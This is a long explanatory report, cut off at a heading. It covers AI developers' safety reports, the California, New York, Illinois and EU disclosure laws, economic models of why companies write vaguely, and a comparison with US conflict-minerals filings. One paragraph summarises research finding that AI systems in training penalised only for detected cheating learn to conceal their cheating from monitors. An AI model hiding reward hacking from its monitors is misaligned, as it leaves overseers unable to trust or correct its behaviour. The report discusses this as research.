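# How accurate will AI developers' own safety reports be?

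## What do AI developers report about safety, and what counts as accurate?

Companies that build artificial intelligence models write and publish their own reports on how safe the models are. They explain what a model is for, what it can do, how staff tested it for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, and which problems remain. Readers have to trust the company on most points. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on a released model, but they usually cannot see the training data, the tests that the company ran but did not report, or the models that it keeps for its own use.

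Nearly all of this reporting was voluntary until mid-2025. California and the European Union now require some of it, and New York and Illinois will start to in January 2027.

### The documents

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Researchers led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed the format in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as short texts written mostly by model developers and suited mostly to readers who work in machine learning. Documentation is inconsistent outside the large companies. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, held more than 1.7 million of them by mid-2025, and over half of its repositories had incomplete documentation.

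A system card is a longer document that a developer publishes with a major model. It reports capability and safety tests of the model as deployed, together with the filters, tools and interface around it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises along the whole path from data to product, so documenting the model alone is not enough. The best-known examples now come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers tests before and after release and evaluations by two outside groups, METR and Apollo. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 has long sections on red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. Researchers, journalists, business customers and now state officials read these cards.

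A report's title is a poor guide to its contents, though. Meta has used "system card" for 22 explainers, written for ordinary users, on how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Microsoft publishes similar material as "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly uses model cards.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within nine months. Unlike a card, which describes one model at one point in time, a framework contains promises about future models. Its main readers are regulators, safety researchers and the company's own employees.

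A training-data summary is a public description of the data a developer used to train a model. Lawmakers created its present form, and copyright holders perhaps have the strongest reason to read it.

The last document is the provenance attestation, a signed statement of where a model, dataset or file came from and how it was made. The practice comes from software publishing, where publishers sign their releases so that users can detect tampering. For datasets, Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe a running record of origin and changes, with a cryptographic signature or hash (a digital fingerprint) at each step. They expect engineers, procurement staff and lawyers to use it, but a common standard was still unfinished when they wrote.

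### What the law requires as of December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows developers to include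 these summaries in a system card or model card, so a document that was originally voluntary can now meet a legal requirement. The act backs these duties with civil penalties and prohibits misleading statements.

The compulsory reporting is narrow. A frontier developer below the revenue line need only list such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, not test results. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. Bad medical advice and biased hiring decisions fall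 outside that definition. The law also doesn't require public reports on models that a company uses only in-house. The developer sends summaries of those risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law does not cover them.

California's other law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day and covers many more companies because it has no size threshold. With a few exceptions, California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. The legislature did not define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

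New York and Illinois have both passed modified versions of California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same date. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois law will also require large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

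In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data using the Commission's template, but for models already on the market in August 2025 the deadline is August 2027. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can choose to sign the Code of Practice of July 2025 and use it to show compliance. Those that sign commit to a safety framework and to a report on each covered model. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

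None of these laws requires a signed provenance attestation for a model or a dataset, and the American ones may not last. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

### Four tests of accuracy

In everyday speech an accurate report is a true one. That standard is too weak for safety reports, because a developer can write a hundred pages without one false sentence and still leave the reader badly informed. Four separate tests catch more of what can go wrong:

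- Coverage: does the report address every matter it should?
- Specificity: is a statement definite enough that some finding could show it false?
- Truth: does what is stated match the facts?
- Currency: does the report still match the product or policy after either has changed?

A hypothetical system card says, "The model was extensively tested for biological risk." If the developer's staff spent five weeks on the work, asked the model 600 questions about handling pathogens, and paid four biologists to try to get it to give dangerous instructions, most people would call the testing extensive, and the sentence would be true.

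The sentence is still not specific enough. "Extensively" has no agreed lower limit, and "biological risk" could mean anything from school-level questions to the design of a new virus, so almost nothing short of proof that no one did much testing could show the claim to be false. It is boilerplate that almost any developer could use unchanged in its own card, so readers learn nothing from it about this developer.

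Coverage is judged across the whole card, and the sentence adds very little to it. The reader learns that testing took place, but not the result, whether the safety filters were on, or whether the testers had the final version of the model or one from two months earlier. Someone using a checklist of topics might still tick "biological risk". Currency depends on what the developer does later. If the developer retrains the model in the autumn and doesn't update the card, the sentence will still be true of the version the biologists saw, but customers will read it as describing the product they are using.

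A rewritten version, also invented, reads: "In May, 40 volunteers without laboratory training planned a ten-step procedure. The 20 who had the model, with filters off, got 38 per cent of steps right, and the 20 who had only a search engine got 31 per cent." Unlike the vague sentence, this version is specific enough to challenge. The developer's records could show it to be false, and a statistician could rightly object that two groups of 20 are too small to tell a seven-point difference from luck.

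If a researcher measures accuracy by counting only false statements, the vague card gets a perfect score, and a precise card with one mistake looks worse. Truth is therefore worth scoring only among statements specific enough to check, and the share of statements that are specific enough is also a finding.

Lawmakers have addressed the four tests unevenly. They wrote a good deal about coverage. The ten framework topics are a checklist, and California's legislature justified the law by finding that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient", as quoted by AGORA. The rule on misleading statements addresses truth. For currency, SB 53 requires developers to review the framework yearly, publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and issue a new report whenever they substantially modify a model. Developers have some control over when a modification requires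 a new report, because one of the ten topics is how they decide that a modification is big enough to count.

The laws do the least to make reports specific. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics, and a few general sentences on each might be enough. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. The stronger wording may not change much, but New York's attorney general can cite it when a description is vague. The bill that the Illinois Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, kept California's "approaches" but added risk summaries in machine-readable form so that others could verify claims more easily. It also requires audits, but the auditors will check companies against "their own standards",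 as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. A company that writes a loose framework will therefore find it easier to pass.

### Three causes of inaccuracy

A safety report can mislead because the company doesn't know the truth, because it knows the truth but leaves it out, or because it says something false. Outsiders may not be able to tell which of these happened if, for example, a developer misleadingly writes, "On our pathogen-handling test, the model scored below the average expert."

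A company's statement that its model scored below the experts could mislead readers in three ways. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, and with better prompts it would have beaten the experts. In that case, the staff believe what they wrote. The company may have left out a second test on which the model did beat the experts, which makes the statement true but misleading. Or the model may have scored above the experts and someone wrote "below".

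Ignorance is probably a bigger cause of inaccurate reports in AI than in most industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, describes a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation", so a developer can do its honest best and still misjudge what its model can do. But the report also found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, and much of this involves companies not disclosing things they must already know, such as where they got their data.

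SB 53 treats each cause differently. A company that unknowingly makes a false statement does not violate the law if it acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that knows something but does not want to disclose it may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Only the third case, a knowingly false statement, clearly falls under the ban. Readers can see that a document has been redacted, but they may have no way to notice an omission if the developer never wrote the awkward paragraph.

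The causes also call for different remedies. Better test methods reduce ignorance but not concealment. An auditor with access to the records can find a hidden test or a false score, but will know no more than the company about an ability that no one has measured. The causes are not always easy to separate. A company that decides against running a test because it would have to publish the result is ignorant by choice. In a large company, the team that writes the card may never hear what another team found.

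### Why look at older kinds of reporting

The record of AI safety reporting is too short to show how accurate these reports will become. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing its annual reports on safety incidents until 2027. The law rests on a principle of "trust but verify," under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). It is still unclear whether those checks will happen. Bommasani and colleagues, who proposed the principle, looked for lessons in the history of consumer products and energy.

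Three other regimes are closer to the case of a company that must keep producing documents about itself. In a conflict-minerals report, a US company reports each year where the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in its products came from. In a modern slavery statement, a large company in the UK or Australia describes each year what it has done about forced labour in its operations and supply chains. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. All three regimes depend on self-reporting, and outsiders have measured the quality of the documents in each. Government auditors have reviewed samples of the minerals filings, academics and campaign groups have graded the slavery statements, and software researchers have compared component lists with the software itself. The regimes also differ in how easily an outsider can catch a mistake,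 since a researcher can scan a program in minutes but tracing an ounce of gold back to a mine may be impossible.

The comparison is loose. Thousands of companies file minerals reports and slavery statements, mainly about suppliers several steps away, while a small number of AI developers report on products they built themselves. A manufacturer may not know which smelter its tin came from, but an AI developer has its own training records and test logs, so ignorance should excuse fewer errors in its reports, except where nobody yet knows how to measure the danger.

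## Why would a company write something vague instead of something true or false?

An AI developer knows more about its model than the people who read the system card, and it chooses how much of that knowledge to write down. Economists have studied this situation for decades, usually with a seller and a buyer. One of their best-known results is that, under certain conditions, a seller with something to hide ends up revealing everything. Real markets rarely meet all those conditions, and the ones they fail to meet explain much of why reports are vague.

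### Why hiding bad news should fail

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. Buyers can easily count the apples afterwards, so the seller cannot lie about the number, but he can say as little as he likes. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers will assume it holds exactly six, because if it held more than six, he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they will assume that a box with no label is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that a label allows, the seller does best by printing the true number.

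Economists call this unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the silent ones average 2.9. Silent students above 2.9 then gain by revealing their grades too, which lowers the average of those who remain silent to 2.45, and so on down to the bottom.

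In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. The salesman can be as vague as he likes, but the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman gains nothing from vagueness. If readers of system cards behaved like this, they would assume the worst about any developer that left out its pathogen tests, so the developer would publish them. A law against lying would then make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

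Grossman and Milgrom both acknowledged how much they had assumed. Grossman set aside claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can check what "best" means. "The model was extensively tested" has the same problem. Milgrom assumed a buyer who could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which readers of a system card cannot do.

### What keeps companies quiet

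Disclosure often costs a company money. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye calls information proprietary if releasing it reduces the present value of the company's cash flows. A company with such information will disclose it only if the truth is better than what readers would otherwise assume by more than the cost of disclosure. The cut-off T solves T − c = E[x | x ≤ T], where c is the cost and the right-hand side is the average among those who stay silent. Suppose revealing a grade harms a student as much as losing 0.3 grade points. Everyone below 2.6 then stays silent. Employers assume that the silent students average 2.3, so a student with 2.6 would gain 0.3 by revealing the grade, and the harm would cancel that gain. If the harm reaches a full point, no one reveals a grade.

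AI developers have plenty of reasons to withhold details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists several for models that companies use in-house. Figures on computing power could alert competitors to a new training run, and a description of the monitoring system could show an attacker where it is weak. A developer that admits its models work for long periods with little human oversight may attract a regulator's attention. The paper suggests publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence. This may well be the best compromise available, but the public would get the vaguer version.

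Companies also stay quiet when readers cannot tell whether the company knows anything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. Suppose that one student in five has not yet received any grades and cannot prove it. Employers can no longer assume that a silent student has poor grades, because some silent students have no grades yet and are average on the whole. Students with poor grades can hide among them. With the grades spread as before, every student with an average below about 2.62 stays silent, and employers rate all silent applicants at that level. As the share of students without grades rises, more of the others can hide.

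Tests for dangerous capabilities fit this model well, since a result missing from a system card could mean that nobody ran the test or that somebody ran it and disliked the result. Training data fits less well, because the developer has the records and is more likely to be silent for fear of copyright suits or losing trade secrets. Dye's managers also did not choose to be uninformed, but Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish findings about internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely.

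Checking a report also costs money. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) modelled two parties, only one of whom knows how much money a project has made. The other can find out only through an audit, which the informed party pays for. If fixed rules determine when to audit, the best contract requires an audit only when the informed party reports poor results. Otherwise, that party pays a set amount, because a payment cannot depend on facts that only one side knows. Bonds work this way. A firm pays the agreed sum, and nobody audits its books unless it says it can't pay.

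Likewise, if customers never check safety reports, a careful developer and a careless one that write the same sentence will get the same price, so accuracy earns nothing. The rule of checking only bad reports would work poorly here, however. Townsend's firm asks for an audit when its results are bad because the audit reduces what it owes. A developer with bad results has no such reason to admit them, so an inspector who looked only at admitted problems would catch no lies. Townsend also found that random checks can do better than a fixed rule, and they seem to suit safety reports better.

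### What happens when nobody can check at all

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender whose statements carry no direct penalty and can't be checked, and a receiver with somewhat different interests. They proved that the sender will reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two sides' interests are closer.

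A made-up example shows why the messages are so coarse. A model's true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer wants readers to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. It doesn't want them to believe a much lower figure, because careless customers cause accidents. If the developer published a number, readers would add 10 to it, so the developer would subtract more, and soon readers would learn nothing from the numbers.

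Readers can still believe a developer that uses only two words, though, with "low" for any risk under 70 and "high" for anything above. They will guess 35 when they see "low" and 85 when they see "high". A developer whose true figure is 70 wants them to believe 60, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 70 it prefers "low" and above 70 it prefers "high", so it uses both words truthfully. "Low" is less informative because it covers more than twice as wide a range as "high". A third word would not be credible unless the developer's interests were closer to the readers', and even two words would not be credible if the developer wanted readers to guess 25 points too low.

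Actual safety reports mix this kind of talk with claims that are riskier to fake. A system card, for example, puts test scores that someone might be able to reproduce next to adjectives such as "robust". Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, modelled a sender who can use both kinds of message, one with no penalty for misreporting and one with a penalty.

Companies sometimes have honest reasons to be vague. *Explaining vague language* (2024) discusses formal scenarios in which vague wording is strictly better than precise wording. A tester who is unsure whether a model's true score is 35 or 45 per cent informs readers better by writing "around 40" than by writing "40.0".

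### Are readers sceptical enough?

Unravelling also requires readers who notice what is missing and assume the worst. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) tested this in *Spin Doctors* with 158 people in a Munich laboratory. Each sender received a number from 0 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess high, while the receiver earned more by guessing accurately. Senders could not lie, but in one version they could name any range that contained their number, and someone with a 2 would typically say "2 to 5". A sceptical receiver would guess 2, but a naive one would guess the middle of the range, 3.5. The researchers classified 43 per cent of receivers as naive.

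In the other version, senders had to give the exact number or say nothing. They disclosed only 51.5 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent when they could be vague. Naive receivers still guessed more accurately under the strict rule. Across all receivers, the improvement was statistically clear only when the researchers excluded senders who had played against their own interests. Receivers also became more sceptical over the 15 rounds, but they saw the true number after every round, whereas readers of a system card may never learn the true answer.

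A company can obscure unfavourable facts with length as well as with vagueness. In Milgrom's model, when the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A busy buyer given a hundred-page system card will probably read only the summary.

Unlike the Munich senders, companies can lie. In *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) ran a two-player game in which a leader privately knew how valuable a joint project was and sometimes had reason to hide it. Leaders who had to be precise frequently lied. When the rules allowed vague messages, leaders used those instead, and the other players did not seem to realise what was being hidden. Together, the two experiments suggest that people who can no longer be vague will often lie if they can, and otherwise go silent.

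### A worked example

To put the same choice in money, suppose a developer has an unwelcome test result and three ways to write it up. The figures are illustrative. Publishing the result in full would cost $20 million in lost secrets and lawsuits. A false statement would cost $201 million in fines and lost reputation if anyone found out, but the chance of that is 5 per cent, so the expected cost is $10.05 million. A vague statement would cost nothing, because no finding could contradict it, so the developer will choose that.

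Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that customers will reject a vague report, which would lose the developer $100 million in sales. Vagueness then has an expected cost of $30 million, so lying, still at $10.05 million, becomes the cheapest choice, even though the customers wanted an honest report. If the chance of catching a lie also rises to 20 per cent, the expected cost of lying rises to $40.2 million and the developer does best to publish the truth.

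| Do buyers reject vague reports? | Chance of catching a lie | Full disclosure | False statement | Vague statement | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5% | $20m | $10.05m | $0 | Vague |
| Yes, 30% of the time | 5% | $20m | $10.05m | $30m | False |
| No | 20% | $20m | $40.2m | $0 | Vague |
| Yes, 30% of the time | 20% | $20m | $40.2m | $30m | Full disclosure |

Better detection does not help by itself either. In the third row, an auditor would catch one lie in five, but the developer can make a vague statement instead of lying, and the auditor can only confirm it. Buyers' demands and checking are both needed. With these numbers, the chance of detection must be above roughly 10 per cent and the chance of rejection above 20 per cent. A government that left detection at 5 per cent and relied on punishment would have to roughly double the cost of being caught, to more than $400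 million.

The result in the last row could also easily change. If the honest report would put off customers and cost another $15 million in sales, full disclosure would cost $35 million and the developer would go back to being vague. The example also assumes that the company cares only about expected cost. Many people would refuse to sign a false report at any price, and a company run by such people would respond to its customers' demands by publishing the truth for $20 million. A less scrupulous competitor would pay about half as much by publishing a false report. So customers' demands improve some reports even when nobody checks them, but they also make honesty more expensive than lying.

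*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) found a similar pattern in a mathematical model of AI systems in training. When developers penalise only the cheating that a monitor detects, concealed cheating replaces open cheating wherever the AI system avoids more in penalties than it loses by hiding. A larger penalty makes concealment more advantageous. The analogy with companies is loose, because a model in training learns from many attempts and a developer publishes only a few system cards a year. Still, any buyer can see vagueness by reading a report but can't spot a false test score that way, so doubling the punishment for vagueness in the example would only make lying more attractive.

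Hochberg also found that honest reports can replace concealment if the reward for them is large enough. For companies, the equivalent might be to lower the cost of disclosure, for example by letting a developer show sensitive results to a regulator in confidence. If that cost fell below $10 million, a developer would do better by being honest than by lying, even with a 5 per cent chance of detection, provided that buyers still rejected vague reports.

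Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that detection matters this much. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, found that ski resorts reported substantially more snowfall than comparable government sources did. The gap was wider at weekends, when exaggeration is probably more profitable. An earlier working paper (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2012) found that exaggeration fell sharply after a new iPhone feature made it easier for skiers to share information about conditions on the slopes, especially at resorts with better reception. An AI company's exaggerations would be harder to catch than a ski resort's, because hardly anyone outside the company can see how its staff tested a model.

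### Does a published record keep developers honest?

Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that reports on internal models are hard to verify and that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check. Even so, they think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead". The frameworks published under SB 53 form a written record, which will help regulators and others hold a company to account if its claims later prove incomplete, inaccurate or misleading.

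The example gives this argument some support. The example included the 5 per cent chance of detection only once, but a published claim stays public and can be exposed later. Employees leave and talk, researchers return to old claims, and an accident can lead investigators back to the original report. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent each year, the expected cost of the lie would be $19.6 million over two years, still slightly less than the cost of disclosure. Over three years, the chance of exposure would reach about 14 per cent and the expected cost would rise to $28.7 million, making disclosure cheaper than lying.

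Whether the risk builds up like this depends on the claim. A developer may replace a model within a year, after which few people will care how it was tested. Very few outsiders can examine a model used only in-house, and the risk summaries that SB 53 requires for such models are not public. For such claims, the yearly chance of exposure could be well below 5 per cent.

The bigger weakness is that a record discourages only false statements that evidence could contradict. If a company writes "we take a rigorous approach to internal risk", that sentence will be as hard to disprove in three years as it is today. Charnock and colleagues are probably right that outright lies in prominent public documents will be uncommon. But the fear of leaving evidence also gives companies a reason to write less that could serve as evidence, so it may make their reports vaguer as well as discouraging lies.

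### How vague wording spreads

A published report also gives other companies' lawyers something to copy. When a disclosure law is new, nobody knows how little detail the regulator will accept. A lawyer could read SB 53's list of ten topics as requiring ten paragraphs or fifty pages. Once the first filings are public and some short ones have drawn no penalty, the lawyer can take those as a guide. Copying them saves drafting time and is safer than writing something original, because the client can point to others who wrote the same thing if the regulator objects, and each extra detail is one more statement that could turn out to be wrong.

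Each company that copies vague wording makes it harder to challenge, because the regulator would have to penalise what has become normal practice. Copied wording has been a problem in modern slavery statements. Such wording can spread without anyone planning it. In Hochberg's model, a behaviour spreads as long as its payoff is above average. Behaviours that escape detection may be rare at first, so a penalty can seem to work for some time before it fails. Disclosure rules could fail in the same way, with careful reports in the first year and less detailed ones later.

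Companies may copy good reports as well. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer may improve its practices to be seen as "best in class", particularly when competitors publicly do better. But that requires somebody to notice the difference and reward it, while vague wording spreads by default. Only a few companies are large enough to face SB 53's full requirements, so one or two early filings could set the pattern for all of them. If a regulator sends the first vague framework back for more detail, it changes the template that other companies' lawyers will use. This is much easier than objecting to the same paragraph three years later, when every developer has adopted it.

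## What happened when US companies had to report where their minerals came from?

Every year since 2014, about a thousand companies have told the US government where the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from, or that they could not find out. Government auditors read a random sample of each year's filings from 2014 to 2023, so their reviews can show whether the reports improved with practice.

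### What the rule requires

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a July 2010 law mostly about banks, dealt with the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where armed groups were making money from mines. Congress required companies to report on the metal they bought from the region but did not forbid them to buy it. It hoped that publicity would push companies towards cleaner suppliers and reduce the armed groups' income. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2012.

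GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) describes the steps a company must follow under the rule. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.) The company first decides whether any product it makes, or pays another firm to make, needs any of the four metals, such as the gold and tantalum in a phone. If so, it must carry out a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out whether the metal may have come from the DRC or one of its neighbours. The SEC requires the company to design this inquiry reasonably and conduct it in good faith, but did not specify what it must involve.

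If the company has reason to believe that the metal may come from those countries and may not be scrap, it moves on to due diligence, using a recognised method to trace the metal's source and everyone who handled it. If it still has reason to suspect that the metal came from the region, it must file a longer report on the smelters, the countries of origin and its efforts to find the mine.

The last step is an independent audit, which since 2014 has been required only if a company describes its products as "DRC conflict free". The auditor checks whether the company's due diligence follows the recognised method and whether the company did what it says it did, but does not have to find out where the metal came from.

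### A quick gain, then a slow one

GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) gives estimates for the first step, the country-of-origin inquiry, in all ten years. GAO based them on samples of about 100 filings, so each percentage could be off by up to 10 points.

| Year of filing | Companies that filed | Gave a preliminary answer on origin | Could not tell | Gave no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% | 67% | 2.5% |
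| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% | 27% | 17% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 33% | 4% |

The share of companies that could say where their minerals came from rose by 19 percentage points in the second year. Later changes are hard to distinguish from chance. Each figure has a 10-point margin of error, so two years must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The share was 14 points higher in 2023 than in 2015, and GAO calls that rise statistically significant. A year earlier, GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) had found no significant change since 2015.

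On average, about 50 per cent of companies had an answer about where their minerals came from in 2015–17, and about 60 per cent did in 2021–23. So after the second year, the share rose by about ten points in six years, around half the gain between the first year and the second.

Part of that apparent improvement may have come from companies dropping out. A fifth fewer companies filed in 2023 than in 2015. SEC officials attributed the decline to causes such as mergers and companies leaving the stock market, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies may have stopped filing because they expect no penalty. If the companies with the least to report were the most likely to stop filing, the average would have risen even if no company wrote a better report.

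The bar for an answer is also low. GAO groups companies that had "no reason to believe" their metal came from the region with those that established it came from elsewhere. More encouragingly, the whole increase came from companies admitting a possible link. The share saying their metal might have come from the DRC or its neighbours rose from 29 per cent in 2015 to 47 per cent in 2023.

### What companies knew after a closer look

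In 2023 an estimated 94 per cent of filers went on to due diligence. Of these, 62 per cent could not determine whether their metal came from the region, 33 per cent said it might have, and 5 per cent gave no clear answer. People easily misreport these figures, because the 62 per cent includes companies that had no answer at the first step either. GAO's web summary of the 2022 filings wrongly stated that 51 per cent of companies had found that their metal might have come from the region. The correct figure was 35 per cent, and 51 per cent was the share that had given any answer.

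Out of every 100 companies that filed in 2023, roughly 58 did due diligence and still did not know where their metal came from, 31 said it might have come from the region, 5 were unclear, and 6 stopped before due diligence. Due diligence seems to have made some companies less sure. After the first step, about 16 in 100 had said their metal came from elsewhere or from scrap. At least nine of those 16 must have gone on to due diligence, and GAO found no company that still said so afterwards.

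Companies knew even less about whether their purchases had helped armed groups, which was the question Congress cared about. According to GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016), about 97 per cent of the companies that did due diligence in 2015 could not say. By 2023 the share that could say had reached 15 per cent, probably a real but small improvement.

Every one of those companies reported that armed groups had not benefited, as did every company with an answer in the 2020 sample. Yet the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in the eastern DRC between 2021 and 2023 and often found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering. They did so at 55 per cent of the small gold mines and 35 per cent of the small mines for the other three metals. This does not prove any company wrong, since a company may buy from a mine free of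 such interference or from another continent. But no filing in either sample reported that armed groups had benefited.

Readers can't reasonably assume the worst about companies that gave no answer, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would, because most of these companies probably don't know the answer. The Department of Commerce also reported that it could not tell which smelters' minerals had financed armed groups, as leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) pointed out in a letter to President Trump. A company that found damaging information could therefore write "unable to determine" and look like all the others, much as Dye's informed managers can hide among the uninformed.

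The filings did become less vague. Among companies that did due diligence, the share reporting that they could not determine the origin of their minerals rose from 44 per cent in 2020 to 62 per cent in 2023, while the share giving no clear answer fell from 18 to 5 per cent. The combined share rose from 62 to 67 per cent, a difference well within sampling error. Companies therefore knew about as much as before, but more of those that did not know the origin said so in their filings.

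### How the answers travel, and where they go wrong

Few of these companies buy ore themselves, and a phone maker may be many firms away from the nearest mine. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, describe how chains of separate suppliers have replaced the corporation that made most things in-house. This can cut costs, but it limits a company's ability to monitor where its supplies come from.

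So the phone maker sends its suppliers a questionnaire. An estimated 95 per cent of companies surveyed their suppliers in 2023, and nearly all of them used the same form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. The aim is to trace the metal back, supplier by supplier, to the smelter or refiner that processed it, and to report its name to the phone maker. The smelter is the most useful point to reach because there are relatively few smelters, and because they mix ore from different sources, which makes the metal's origin hard to verify afterwards.

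The phone maker then compares its list of smelters with the results of an audit programme. The best-known programme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, sends independent assessors to examine how each smelter manages its purchases, and lists the smelters that meet its standard. In 2023, 79 per cent of companies used data from such a programme, and a few now drop smelters that fail the audit.

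Information gets lost or distorted all along this route. Of the companies that ran a survey in 2023, 42 per cent reported that some suppliers had not replied, and 43 per cent of all filers reported incomplete or inaccurate answers. Suppliers often list every smelter they deal with for any product, so the phone maker may be told about smelters that have nothing to do with its phones. Smelters treat the countries they buy from as a commercial secret, and some audit programmes disclose only a risk category or a combined list of countries for all the smelters they cover. Experts also told GAO that auditors sometimes lack the time to audit properly and that programmes occasionally pass a smelter that should have failed.

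The most serious failures happen between the mine and the smelter. The usual safeguard there is to bag ore from an approved mine, attach an identifiable tag, and record the bag's journey to the point of export. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had let through ore that carried tags from approved mines but came from unapproved ones, some of them occupied by armed groups. United Nations investigators have also found smugglers using genuine paperwork to launder illegal ore.

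If the tag is wrong, the report will be false even if everyone further down the chain is honest. The smelter's auditor sees valid documents, the suppliers pass on the name of an approved smelter, and the phone maker reports what its suppliers told it. More secure record-keeping doesn't solve this. Some people GAO interviewed recommended blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter, but others pointed out that it depends on the accuracy of the data first entered. An AI developer that buys training data from a broker has much the same problem.

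Gold is harder to trace than the other three metals because it is valuable and easy to carry and melt down. Legally exporting gold from small mines in the DRC could cost 12 to 19 per cent of its value in taxes, fees and transport. UN investigators reported in 2019 that most of this gold left the country illegally, usually for Dubai. The refiner Metalor and the University of Lausanne have developed a promising test that doesn't rely on paperwork. It compares the chemical make-up of gold with samples from the mine that supposedly produced it.

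### Wording that commits nobody

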